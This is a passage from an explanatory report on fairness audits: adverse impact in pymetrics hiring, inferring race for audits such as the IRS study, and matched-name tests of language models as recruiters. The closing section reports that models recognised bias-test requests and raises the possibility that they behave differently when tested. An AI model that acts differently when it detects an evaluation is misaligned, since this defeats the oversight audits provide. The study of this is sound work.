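| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
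| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

Every group passes in the pooled data, where the ratio of the Black to the White selection rate is 0.90. The paper's tables give 0.839 for Black applicants, which also passes. The figures apparently differ because the tables average over positions that each have their own most selected group. When positions are tested separately, 82 of the 772 show adverse impact against Black applicants, and those 82 received 39,986 applications from Black applicants. The shortfall was 11,513 applications for Black applicants and 29,320 for Asian applicants, who applied in much larger numbers.

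Grouping positions by occupation also hid most of the adverse impact. The ratio for an occupation fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where it was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. Adverse impact by sex alone was rare, affecting women in 17 positions and men in one. Compared with the combination of race and sex that had the highest selection rate, Black women faced adverse impact in 8.5% of the positions tested, but those positions received 44% of Black women's applications.

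The 25.9% is a share of applications. The headline of a Fortune article, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), applies it to applicants, but 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of the 82 positions. The 25.9% is much higher than the 10.6% of positions partly because a z-test detects a gap more easily where many people apply, so popular positions are more likely to be flagged. Some of the positions that passed may have had too few applicants for the test to detect a gap.

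Missing data are the main weakness. About 60% of applicants have no race on record, in part because each employer decides whether pymetrics may ask. Bommasani and colleagues had no names from which to infer race and did not try to infer it, so they could test fewer than half of the 1,746 positions for adverse impact against Black applicants. They expect their results to understate the total, which is probably right for the number of people affected. But the 10.6% could be too high or too low, because employers that let pymetrics ask about race may differ from those that don't.

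### Applicants rejected everywhere

Because each applicant had one identification number across all employers, Bommasani and colleagues could also measure how often the tool rejected the same person every time. Some applicants would be rejected everywhere by chance, so the researchers calculated what share to expect if each position kept its own rejection rate but the decisions were independent. For three positions that reject 40%, 50% and 30% of applicants, the expected share is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 6%.

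Among people who applied to four positions, the tool rejected 10% from all four. If every position had the average rejection rate of 42%, independent decisions would give a baseline of about 3%. Among those who applied to exactly ten, it rejected 4% from all ten, but that is only about 21 of the 522 people in this group. The observed rate was above the baseline for every number of applications, and the overall difference is far too large to be due to chance.

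Shared scoring is a plausible cause. Pymetrics keeps an applicant's game results for 330 days and reuses them for later applications, and 42 of its models served positions at more than one company. To test whether applying more widely would help, the researchers had pymetrics score a random sample of 939 applicants on 495 models. Each applicant got at least 52 recommendations. But people don't apply for every job, and in a simulation limited to positions connected by shared applicants, a person needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

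Bommasani and colleagues compare these results with an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the independence baseline accurately predicted repeated rejection. The comparison is limited because Kline and colleagues designed their applications to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability, and a weak applicant may be turned down everywhere by employers who decide independently. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper on the same idea, accepts that some people can be justifiably rejected from every opportunity, such as would-be lawyers who have not passed the bar exam. The 2026 data show that rejections cluster on the same people, but they can't show how much of the clustering comes from having a single provider, because they contain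 no independent measure of ability.

### Why an earlier audit passed the same product

In summer 2020, researchers from Northeastern University audited pymetrics and passed it. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues call this a cooperative audit in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, meaning that outsiders test a system with the company's consent and with access to its code. Pymetrics funded the work through a grant to the university, which it paid in full before it saw the findings. Some of its staff co-authored the paper. The auditors kept the right to publish unfavourable results and did not tell the company which tests they would run.

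The auditors inspected pymetrics's working files for seven completed models and the data for one of them. Before pymetrics deploys a model, it tests the model on what it calls a bias group, typically more than 10,000 past players of its games, with equal proportions from each racial and gender group. The lowest group pass rate must be at least 0.8 times the highest. If the model fails this test, pymetrics retrains it or abandons it.

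Wilson and colleagues confirmed that the code ran this check correctly and that the models took no demographic information as input. They tried and failed to get a biased model past the check by feeding in manipulated data about a client's employees. The software let data scientists upload a model without checking it, but a second data scientist had to review each model and a checklist of more than 100 questions. The auditors considered that a reasonable safeguard.

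Both results can be correct because an impact ratio depends on the people assessed as well as the model. Suppose a model passes 55% of the White players and 50% of the Black players in the bias group, a ratio of 0.91. An employer then recruits through a finance course whose students are mostly White and happen to play the games in a way the model scores highly. If 66% of the White applicants and 50% of the Black applicants pass, the ratio for that position is 0.76. The model is the same, but the White applicants play differently from the White players in the bias group, which is covariate shift within one group.

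Wilson and colleagues acknowledged that they could not directly audit the make-up of the bias group and that it might not represent the people who apply for a given job. Pymetrics said it retested deployed models on real applicants and replaced any that failed, but checking this was outside the audit's scope. The 2026 study covers four years of real applications, which may include some scored by models that pymetrics later withdrew. It also covers 555 models, some of which pymetrics may have customized for clients, while the 2020 results apply only to the standard process.

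*Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, the longer report of the audit by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, concludes that the process "does result in models that conform to the four-fifths rule". This is true for the bias group, but an employer could easily read it as a statement about its own applicants.

pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment* presents an audit that still pools results across positions and gives none for separate positions. The firm BABL AI completed it in July 2025 for New York City's Local Law 144, using 2024 data. Black applicants had the highest selection rate of the main racial groups, 59%, and the lowest impact ratio among those groups was 0.91. Race was unknown for about two-thirds of applicants. The new figures could reflect a real improvement since 2022 or gaps in individual positions that cancel out, and the published summary does not include enough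 detail to tell which. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond when Lichtenberg asked for comment on the 2026 study.

### What a gap in selection rates leaves open

A low impact ratio doesn't show that the tool rejected qualified people, since the groups may differ in the share of applicants who are qualified, as in the hiring table. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how qualified the applicants were. They point out that US investigators can open a case without one, but such a measure would matter a great deal to the outcome of the case.

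The ratio also depends on who applies. Suppose an employer's tool selects 60 of 100 Black applicants and 60 of 100 White applicants. The employer then advertises more widely in Black neighbourhoods, and 50 more Black people apply, most of them with less experience. The tool selects 10 of them. The Black selection rate drops to 47% and the impact ratio to 0.78, below the four-fifths line, although the number of Black applicants selected rises from 60 to 70. An auditor who compares two years of records should therefore check whether recruitment changed between them.

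Selection rates also don't show whether the games measure anything useful, because the records would look the same whether or not they did. Neither Bommasani and colleagues nor the 2020 auditors tested whether people who score well do the job well. If they don't, the tool is shutting people out for no benefit. If they do, the employer has a partial justification for using it, although a different test might work equally well with a smaller gap.

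The cause is also unknown. In an interview with Smith (2026) in *Q&A*, Sarah Bana guessed that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. She said that someone living in poverty may play differently in a balloon-popping game that measures risk tolerance. The employees used as models may also be mostly from one group. Bana said the study has no causal evidence for any of this.

### When only the selected have outcomes

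An auditor could use error rates to answer some of these questions, but employers usually have labels only for the people they selected. This would be true in the hiring table if the employer had interviewed only those it invited.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 400 | 400 |
| Invited | 200 | 140 |
| Invited and found to be qualified | 160 | 80 |
| Rejected, qualification unknown | 200 | 260 |

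The two remaining comparisons suggest opposite biases. Group B's selection rate is only 0.70 times group A's, so the model looks too strict with group B. But only 57% of the invited applicants from group B were qualified, compared with 80% from group A, so it also looks too lenient with group B. Neither comparison reveals that the two groups had equal true-positive and false-positive rates, as the full table showed.

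The auditor can't calculate the true-positive rates without knowing how many qualified people the employer rejected. In group B the number could be from 0 to 260, which puts the true-positive rate between 24% and 100%. For group A the range is 44% to 100%. If the auditor left out the unlabelled applicants, both groups would appear to have true-positive and false-positive rates of 100%, because everyone with a label was invited.

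The problem is harder to notice when the labels come from an earlier selection. An auditor who tests a new model on last year's interviewees will have both high and low scores to compare, and the error rates will look normal. But if last year's recruiters demanded more of group B, the labelled people from group B will be unusually strong, and the results may not hold for ordinary applicants.

The most direct remedy is to collect labels for some of the people the model would reject. Bana advises employers to let a random subset of applicants through the first stage and see how they do. In this example, the employer could interview a random tenth of those it would otherwise reject, 20 from group A and 26 from group B. On average, it would find 4 qualified people in group A and 2 in group B. Multiplying by ten gives estimates of 40 and 20 qualified people among the rejected, and so a true-positive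 rate of 80% in both groups.

With samples this small, one more qualified person among the 26 would lower the estimate for group B from 80% to 73%. An employer would therefore have to interview far more than 46 extra people, or repeat the exercise over several seasons, before an auditor could rely on the comparison.

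## Estimating group differences when group membership is not recorded

An auditor can compare groups directly only if the records include each person's group, and often they don't. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) reports that US rules generally bar lenders from collecting an applicant's race or ethnicity, except for mortgages, where the law requires it. In the European Union, data-protection law restricts the use of data on race and health. Medical records often lack a patient's group or list one that someone else chose. Where deployers may ask, many people don't answer, and most applicants in the pymetrics records had no race on file.

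### Asking, linking and inferring

The auditor can ask the deployer to survey the people concerned. LinkedIn does this, but only about 6% of its US members have reported their race, according to *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026). The LinkedIn researchers tried to correct statistically for who chooses to answer, and they got the direction of the bias right but could not reliably estimate its size.

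A second option is to link the records to another dataset that contains the attribute. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) matched US taxpayers by name and address to North Carolina's voter register, which records race, and found a unique match for 47%, or about 2.5 million people. Such a match is likely to miss people who aren't registered to vote or who have recently moved.

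The third option is to infer the attribute from other information. This works for race because census tables show how surnames and neighbourhoods relate to it. Names and addresses reveal very little about disability, so an auditor would normally need a survey or linked records.

### Working out a probability from a surname and an address

The standard US method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Let *r* be a racial group, *s* a surname and *g* a place. By the rules of probability,

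P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*r* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*, *s*) ÷ P(*g* | *s*)

Census tables give the first factor, the share of people with the surname who belong to the group. No table gives the second, the share of the group's members with that surname who live in the place. BISG replaces it with P(*g* | *r*), the share of the whole group who live there. This assumes that within a racial group, surname and place of residence are unrelated. The probabilities for all groups must add up to 1, so

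P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*r* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*) ÷ the sum of the same product over all groups

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are White, and one of them lives in a district with 0.1% of the country's Black population and 0.4% of its White population.

- Black: 0.60 × 0.001 = 0.0006
- White: 0.40 × 0.004 = 0.0016
- Probability of being Black: 0.0006 ÷ (0.0006 + 0.0016) = 27%

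A common extension, BIFSG, also multiplies by how common the person's first name is in each group. If the first name is twice as common among Black people as among White people, the probability rises to 0.0012 ÷ 0.0028, or 43%.

The assumption can fail, for example when relatives with the same surname live near each other. The method also works much better for some groups than for others. *De-Biasing the Bias* (Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues, 2024) cites an evaluation that compared random members of a group with random non-members, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The method gave the member the higher probability of belonging to the group 93% to 95% of the time for the Asian, Black, Hispanic and White groups, but only 77% of the time for multiracial people and 61% for American Indians and Alaska Natives.

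### Two estimates that go wrong differently

An auditor can assign each person to the likeliest group, or weight everyone by the probabilities, so that the person above counts as 0.27 of a Black person and 0.73 of a White one. Weighting is better for counting the people in each group. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) tested both methods on Florida voters, who report their own race. Assignment overstated the White share by 5.8 percentage points, while weighting understated it by 1.4.

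Both methods can badly misestimate gaps in outcomes. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two neighbourhoods of 100 loan applicants each. The richer one has 70 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and the poorer one has the reverse. The auditor knows only where people live, so they assign each applicant in the richer neighbourhood a 70% probability of belonging to group A. The first two lending policies below come from the paper, and the third reverses the second.

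| Approval rates | True gap (A minus B) | Gap by likeliest group | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer area 100%, poorer area 0%, for both groups | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Richer area: A 70%, B 80%. Poorer area: A 20%, B 30% | 10 points | 46 points | 18.4 points |
| Richer area: A 80%, B 70%. Poorer area: A 30%, B 20% | 30 points | 54 points | 21.6 points |

Under the second policy, the lender approves 73% of applicants in the richer area and 27% in the poorer one. If we assign each person to their most likely group, these are also the estimated rates for A and B, a gap of 46 points. If we instead weight each person by their group probabilities, the estimates are 0.7 × 73 + 0.3 × 27 = 59.2% for A and 40.8% for B, a gap of 18.4 points.

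The error in the weighted estimate has a simple form. Let *Y* be 1 for people who have the outcome, *G* be 1 for members of the group, and *q* be the inferred probability of membership. If the probabilities are calibrated and the gap is the group's rate minus everyone else's, then in a large sample

weighted gap = true gap − average Cov(*Y*, *G* | *q*) ÷ Var(*G*)

If members of the group have the outcome more often than non-members with the same inferred probability, the covariance is positive and the weighted estimate is too small. If members have the outcome less often, the estimate is too large. Under the third policy, the covariance for group A is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.021 in each neighbourhood and the variance is 0.25, so the estimate is 8.4 points too small.

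Assignment can exaggerate or shrink the gap, so it has no such simple rule. It exaggerated the gap in all three rows because people in mostly-A neighbourhoods were richer. Chasalow and colleagues show that within a single place, if names are unrelated to outcomes among people of the same race, assignment shrinks the gap in proportion to the labelling errors. If 20% of the people labelled Black are not Black and 10% of those labelled non-Black are Black, a true gap of 10 points appears as 7.

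Xin and colleagues found both effects in car-insurance prices for 1.85 million North Carolina voters. BIFSG labelled about a third of Black voters as White. Premiums were $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for White voters, based on self-reported race. Mislabelling alone would have reduced the estimated gap to $1.71, but the estimate from inferred race was $3.42 because the errors were related to where people lived. The prices were averages by postcode, age and sex, so location had an unusually large influence.

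Whether a method overstates or understates disparities matters in court. US regulators used BISG in a 2013 case against the car lender Ally Bank that led to a $98 million fine, and critics argued that the method overstated disparities. Chen and colleagues later tested assignment and weighting on about 17 million mortgage applications with self-reported race, with race inferred from location alone. Assignment overstated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and weighting understated them.

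### Reporting a range

Partial identification means reporting every value of the gap consistent with the data and the stated assumptions. Under the third policy, the lender approved 77 people in the richer neighbourhood. Only 70 residents there belong to group A, so between 7 and 30 of those approved belong to group B. In the poorer neighbourhood, the lender approved 23 people, and anywhere from none to all of them could belong to B. Group B therefore received between 7 and 53 of the 100 approvals. The gap could be anything from 86 points in favour of A to 6 points in favour of B, so the data alone don't establish which group had the higher approval rate.

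An auditor who has good reason to assume that A's approval rate was at least as high as B's within each neighbourhood can narrow the range for the gap to between 21.6 and 86 points. The lower limit is the weighted estimate.

Elzayn and colleagues obtain an upper limit from a second estimate. They fit a straight line to the outcome against *q*, and take its slope as the difference between someone who certainly belongs to the group and someone who certainly doesn't. In a large sample,

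linear gap = true gap + average Cov(*Y*, *q* | *G*) ÷ Var(*q*)

This covariance is positive if, within each group, people with a higher inferred probability have the outcome more often. If both covariances have the same sign, the true gap lies between the weighted and linear estimates, and the sign determines which estimate is the upper limit. If they have opposite signs, both estimates are too high or both are too low, so the true gap lies outside the range between them. The range can also be too wide to be useful. For refusals under the third policy, the linear estimate is 135 points, which is an impossible gap.

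### Racial disparity in US tax audits

Elzayn and colleagues applied this to about 148 million US tax returns for 2014, of which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had audited about 780,000. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers inferred it with BIFSG.

| | Black taxpayers' audit rate minus others' | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted estimate | 0.81 points | 2.9 |
| Linear estimate | 1.34 points | 4.7 |

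They used the linked North Carolina records to test whether the true gap lay between these estimates. Both covariances were positive, and data from six other states gave similar results. This strongly supports the range if people who match to voter registers resemble other taxpayers. Without the assumption about covariances, the data could not even show which group the IRS audited more.

Most of the disparity arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for low- and middle-income workers that can be paid as a refund. The gap was between about 2 and 2.9 points among claimants and between 0.10 and 0.18 points among everyone else. The upper limit for non-claimants is less certain because the researchers could not establish the sign of one covariance.

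Black claimants had higher audit rates than other claimants with similar amounts of underreported tax. To find out why, the researchers simulated selection rules on nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers. Rules that targeted overclaimed refundable credits, the stated aim of the main IRS program, selected Black claimants more often than other claimants. Rules that targeted the largest total of underreported tax selected them less often, because the largest sums came from hidden business income, mostly among non-Black taxpayers. The real selection model is confidential and the simulations don't reproduce it, but they show how the choice of target can produce the gap.

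Unanswered audit letters may add to the problem. The IRS generally disallows a claim if the taxpayer doesn't respond, and its research found that Black taxpayers are less likely to respond. *Tax Enforcement*, a report by Congress's watchdog, the GAO, warns that using past results to plan audits could favour returns whose filers don't reply over returns with confirmed errors.

### What the IRS has done since

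IRS Commissioner Werfel wrote in September 2023 that internal work had validated the study's general findings (*Commissioner Werfel letter on audit disparity issues*). The agency introduced a new scoring model in 2024 and planned two pilots of machine-learning models, one aimed at business expenses. It also started 86,521 EITC audits in fiscal 2024, 53% fewer than the 183,607 it started the year before, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by TIGTA, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration.

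Reducing the number of audits affects fewer people, but if the audit rates for Black and other claimants both halve, the ratio between them stays the same. TIGTA found that the IRS had set no measurable goal for reducing the disparity and considered it too early to report results from the new model. The agency agreed to monitor the demographics of the people selected for audit every year, and it uses BIFSG for its own estimates.

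*IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* (CBS News) reports that the IRS has since lost thousands of auditors and other staff, and that its audits collected $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025. *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026) finds that audits still fall overwhelmingly on the richest and poorest taxpayers. This pattern by income doesn't show whether the racial gap has changed.

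### Corrections for uncertain group data

A method called BIRDiE can give a single estimate instead of a range, provided that names are unrelated to outcomes among people of the same race in the same place. Suppose a lender refuses 26% of local applicants with one surname, who each have an 80% probability of being Black, and 14% of those with another, who each have a 20% probability. Write *x* for the Black refusal rate and *w* for the rate for everyone else:

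0.8*x* + 0.2*w* = 26%

0.2*x* + 0.8*w* = 14%

The solution is 30% and 10%, a gap of 20 percentage points. With equal numbers of each surname, the weighted estimate would be 7.2 points. The correction fails if names also indicate something that affects the outcome, such as social class. Elzayn and colleagues expected this in the tax data, citing research that Black Americans with more distinctively Black names have lower incomes and other disadvantages.

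Wastvedt and colleagues calculate ranges for each group's error rates. For a false-negative rate, the auditor chooses plausible limits for the average error in the group probabilities, separately for the model's false negatives and its true positives, and reports the resulting range. In their example, a model that selects women for osteoporosis testing, some differences in false-positive rates remained even with large errors in the group probabilities, as long as those errors were unrelated to the model's mistakes. When the errors were strongly related to the model's mistakes and the inferred group sizes were off by 20%, the ranges for all four groups overlapped.

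Chasalow and colleagues extend inference to groups and countries without name tables. Their method combines lists of typical names, which a language model can write, with data on where groups live. A list alone is unreliable. For example, "Lee" is on the Asian list, but most Florida voters named Lee are White or Black. The full method was about as accurate as BISG on US voters and also performed well on religious sects in Lebanon's voter register.

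### The privacy objection

Inferring race creates sensitive data about people who never agreed to provide it. Osoba and colleagues warn that someone could identify individuals from supposedly anonymous results or reuse the data to discriminate, and that the harm would fall hardest on the groups the audit is meant to protect. But they argue that bias would go undetected without any measurement, and that a deployer can measure it without keeping a record of anyone's race.

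LinkedIn's system first randomly changes some members' self-reported race. It could, for example, keep the true category half the time and otherwise pick one of the other five. A single record is then only weak evidence of that member's race, but analysts can still make estimates for large groups because they know the rate of changes. One team holds the group probabilities, and another holds the model's scores and outcomes. The first team calculates weighted totals from the second team's encrypted figures, the second decrypts only the totals, and the system then deletes the individual data. LinkedIn also sets minimum group sizes, since comparing two totals that differ by one person could reveal that person's data.

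These safeguards reduce the risk of leaks and misuse, but they don't satisfy people who object to any inference about their race. Encryption also doesn't correct the biases of BISG. An outside auditor can use such a system only if the deployer agrees to run it.

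## Matched-pair tests that change one personal trait

An auditor who writes the applications also chooses the applicants' traits, and so does not need to collect or infer anyone's race. The auditor usually submits matched pairs, most often the same application under two names. This design comes from correspondence experiments, in which researchers send made-up applications to real employers and count the replies.

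### From employers to models

Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan made the method famous with *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They sent fictitious résumés with distinctively Black or White names in response to job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. About 6.5% of the résumés with Black names received callbacks, compared with 9.7% of those with White names.

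*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) reports that in the later experiment on 108 large US companies, a Black name lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. The fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the replies that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues could identify only 23 companies as discriminating while holding false alarms to 5%. Men and women got replies at similar rates overall, but according to *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination in the United States*, a summary of the experiment by the research centre J-PAL, some companies preferred women and others men.

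Identifying a single discriminating employer is hard because researchers can send each one only a limited number of fake applications. Kline and colleagues sent about 770 per company on average. A recruiter would also notice the same résumé under two names, so researchers vary other details at random and need large samples to average out their effects. A model normally handles each request separately, so an auditor can submit exactly the same text under both names and repeat this for thousands of jobs. The largest audit of this kind in 2026 gave each model about 60 times as many applications as Kline and colleagues sent to the average company.

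### Building the pairs

The auditor first needs base profiles, which are applications without names. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, started from 2,484 anonymized résumés and made twelve versions of each, for two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. A program checked that the versions differed only in the text the researchers had inserted. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, instead assembled 1,073 résumés from the US Labor Department's standard descriptions of job tasks, which gave them more control but made the applications more uniform. Either way, some profiles should be borderline, because a yes-or-no test can't detect a small preference if changing the name would never change the model's decision.

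The names should come from lists that researchers have tested on people, with several names per group so that the result doesn't depend on one unusual name. It also helps to prompt the model to identify each applicant's group. When Keita and colleagues did this, four models correctly identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time, but the Native American versions only 48% of the time and the White versions 8%. For the White versions, the models mostly answered that the group couldn't be determined. Comparing the Black and White versions in that audit is therefore closer to comparing a Black applicant with one of no apparent race.

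The auditor then assigns the names at random, or pairs every profile with each group equally often. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) report that the schedule in one part of their audit accidentally paired Black names with weaker applications. These averaged 2.96 out of 5 under the original instructions, compared with 3.39 for the applications with White names. When they reworded the instructions, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower. When they compared similar applications, the rewording had changed the gap by only 0.01 points.

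Finally, the auditor should request decisions the same way the deployer does. If the employer uses a finished product, the auditor should submit the applications through the normal application form. If the employer writes its own instructions for a language model (the kind of text-generating system behind chatbots), the auditor should use those instructions with a real job advertisement and ask for answers in the form the employer uses.

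### Analysing the pairs that disagree

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 24,024 pairs to OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and asked whether each applicant should advance to a phone interview. In 953 pairs the model approved only the applicant with the White name, and in 443 it approved only the one with the Black name. The other 22,628 pairs got the same answer under both names. Those pairs add equally to both groups' approval rates, so the gap depends only on the pairs that disagree, which statisticians call discordant. Write *b* for the 953 and *c* for the 443:

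gap = (*b* − *c*) ÷ number of pairs = 510 ÷ 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

If the names made no difference, each discordant pair would be like a coin toss, and each name would win about half of the 1,396. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from half:

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² ÷ (*b* + *c*) = 509² ÷ 1,396 ≈ 186

Subtracting 1 corrects for counts being whole numbers. If the name had no effect, the statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time, so 186 is very strong evidence that the name mattered.

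Pairing gives the test its power. Suppose an auditor submits only 300 pairs, the model approves about half of the applicants, and the discordant pairs split 20 to 8. The gap is 4 points and McNemar's statistic is 4.3, just past the threshold. The pooled z-test for ordinary decision records would ignore the pairing and treat differences between the applications as noise, giving a *z* of about 1, far below its threshold of 1.96.

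McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent. Gao and colleagues used four pairs for each of 6,006 job postings, and answers about the same job may be similar. They therefore resampled whole postings 2,000 times and recalculated the gap each time, which gave a 95% interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

The test also detects only a consistent preference. In the same audit, another model, GPT-oss-120b, gave the two names different answers in 2,803 pairs, nearly 12% of the total, but these split almost evenly, 1,382 to 1,421. Names may affect this model unpredictably, or it may sometimes give different answers to the same request. Language models can do this even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. An auditor can check by submitting some applications twice under the same name.

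Nghiem and colleagues included such repeats when they had four models write nearly a million résumé summaries. The wording differed more between names than between repeats, especially in the sentence that judged the applicant's fit for the job, but no group consistently benefited. When another model made hiring decisions from the summaries, the differences in wording made its decisions less stable. An auditor who compared only average gaps between groups could easily miss this.

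Comparisons with repeats can also mislead. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) show that if scores vary only through bell-curve noise, the range between the highest and lowest of six groups is on average about 2.25 times the difference between two repeats, because the range tends to grow with the number of draws. In an early draft, they had found a ratio of about 2.4 and treated it as a substantial disparity.

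### Fourteen language models as recruiters

Gao and colleagues ran the same test on fourteen models. In each pair, the applicants had the same education, work history, age and gender. The researchers took the names from the lists used in the two experiments on employers, and instructed each model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no. A second test compared male and female names in 48,048 pairs per model. Positive gaps in the table favour White or male names.

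| Model | Approved in race test | White minus Black, in points (95% interval) | Only White / only Black name approved | Male minus female, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 (1.82 to 2.43) | 953 / 443 | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 (−0.48 to 0.21) | 871 / 904 | +0.11 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 (−0.61 to 0.27) | 1,382 / 1,421 | −0.68 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | −0.16 (−0.40 to 0.07) | 428 / 467 | −0.53 |
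| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 (−0.73 to 0.02) | 1,099 / 1,183 | −5.80 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | −0.37 (−0.73 to −0.01) | 926 / 1,016 | −0.03 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | −0.40 (−0.75 to −0.07) | 786 / 881 | no result |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 (−0.87 to −0.35) | 381 / 527 | −1.85 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.67 (−0.87 to −0.47) | 193 / 354 | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 (−0.94 to −0.44) | 404 / 571 | −0.41 |
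| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 (−1.42 to −0.66) | 985 / 1,234 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 (−1.32 to −0.73) | 543 / 792 | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 (−1.91 to −1.29) | 511 / 895 | −0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) | 1,460 / 2,183 | −0.84 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, was the only model to favour White names, and its gap was almost the same as the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues found among employers. All thirteen later models leaned towards Black names. The lean was statistically significant in nine, and in seven after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, ten later models favoured women, and two showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues point out that a preference for Black or female applicants is also unequal treatment.

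The evidence about individual models is strong, but the evidence of a change between generations is weaker because the audit included only one model from 2023. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers reversed the bias through later training in how models should behave, which is plausible, but the audit didn't test it. It is also unclear why GPT-oss-120b approved 13% of applicants in the race test and 45% in the gender test. The instructions were the same, so something else about the runs probably differed.

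### An audit that found no clear gap

Other audits of language models disagree about the direction of bias. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists eight, of which two found that models favoured women or minorities, four found the opposite, and two had mixed results. Lukk suspected that the form of the question partly explained the disagreement and tested this with 600 made-up requests for financial help. Across fourteen models, minority claimants got slightly higher ratings when the models rated requests one at a time, but some groups ranked lower when the models compared requests side by side.

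Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the same reversal happens in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B and Moonshot's Kimi K3. For each field, they paired each of twelve base profiles with 40 names. The models rated single applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked applications in groups of four. The researchers planned 36 comparisons, testing Black, Hispanic and Asian names against White ones, and female names against male ones, in each field and for each form of answer. None was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

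The order of the list had a larger estimated effect than any name, though the difference could be due to chance. Being listed first raised an applicant by 0.11 places in the ranking, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 standard deviations for the largest demographic effect. An auditor who always lists the White applicant first would therefore measure the effects of position and race together.

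An audit can also find no gap because it is too insensitive to detect one. Vohra and Ravikiran tested for this by adding known gaps, called planted disparities, to the data and checking whether their analysis recovered them. In the triage rankings, they recovered a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. They recovered a gap of 0.10 as 0.08, but the interval, −0.07 to 0.22, included zero. The analysis can therefore reliably detect the larger gaps, but not ones as small as those Lukk reported.

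They also used equivalence tests, which put the burden of proof on the claim that there is no important gap. The auditor sets a margin in advance and concludes that the true gap is smaller only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within that margin. For hiring ratings, the margin was 0.090 points, the advantage Lukk had found for Black claimants. Black applicants scored 0.047 points higher than White applicants, and the upper end of the interval was 0.084, so the result passed narrowly.

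For hiring rankings, the margin was 0.067 places, the largest penalty in Lukk, which affected Asian claimants. The first sample was much too small to rule out a penalty of that size, since its interval for Black applicants reached 0.174. Vohra and Ravikiran disclose that they saw this result before deciding to collect four times as many additional rankings. The combined interval reached 0.052, below the margin. The lending and triage rankings were not precise enough to rule out a penalty as large as the margin.

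### Models that recognize the test

A language model may behave differently if it can tell that someone is testing it for bias. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model, in a new session, a request it had received earlier and asked what the request was for. When the request was to rank one application under four names, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They said this of only 2% of disguised rankings, in which the applications also differed in quality, and of none of the requests with a single application.

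The wording of this question also matters. When the models chose from a list of purposes, they called 70% of the disguised rankings fairness tests. But they did the same for 74% of placebo rankings, which contained no difference in race or gender, so the list itself apparently prompted the answer.

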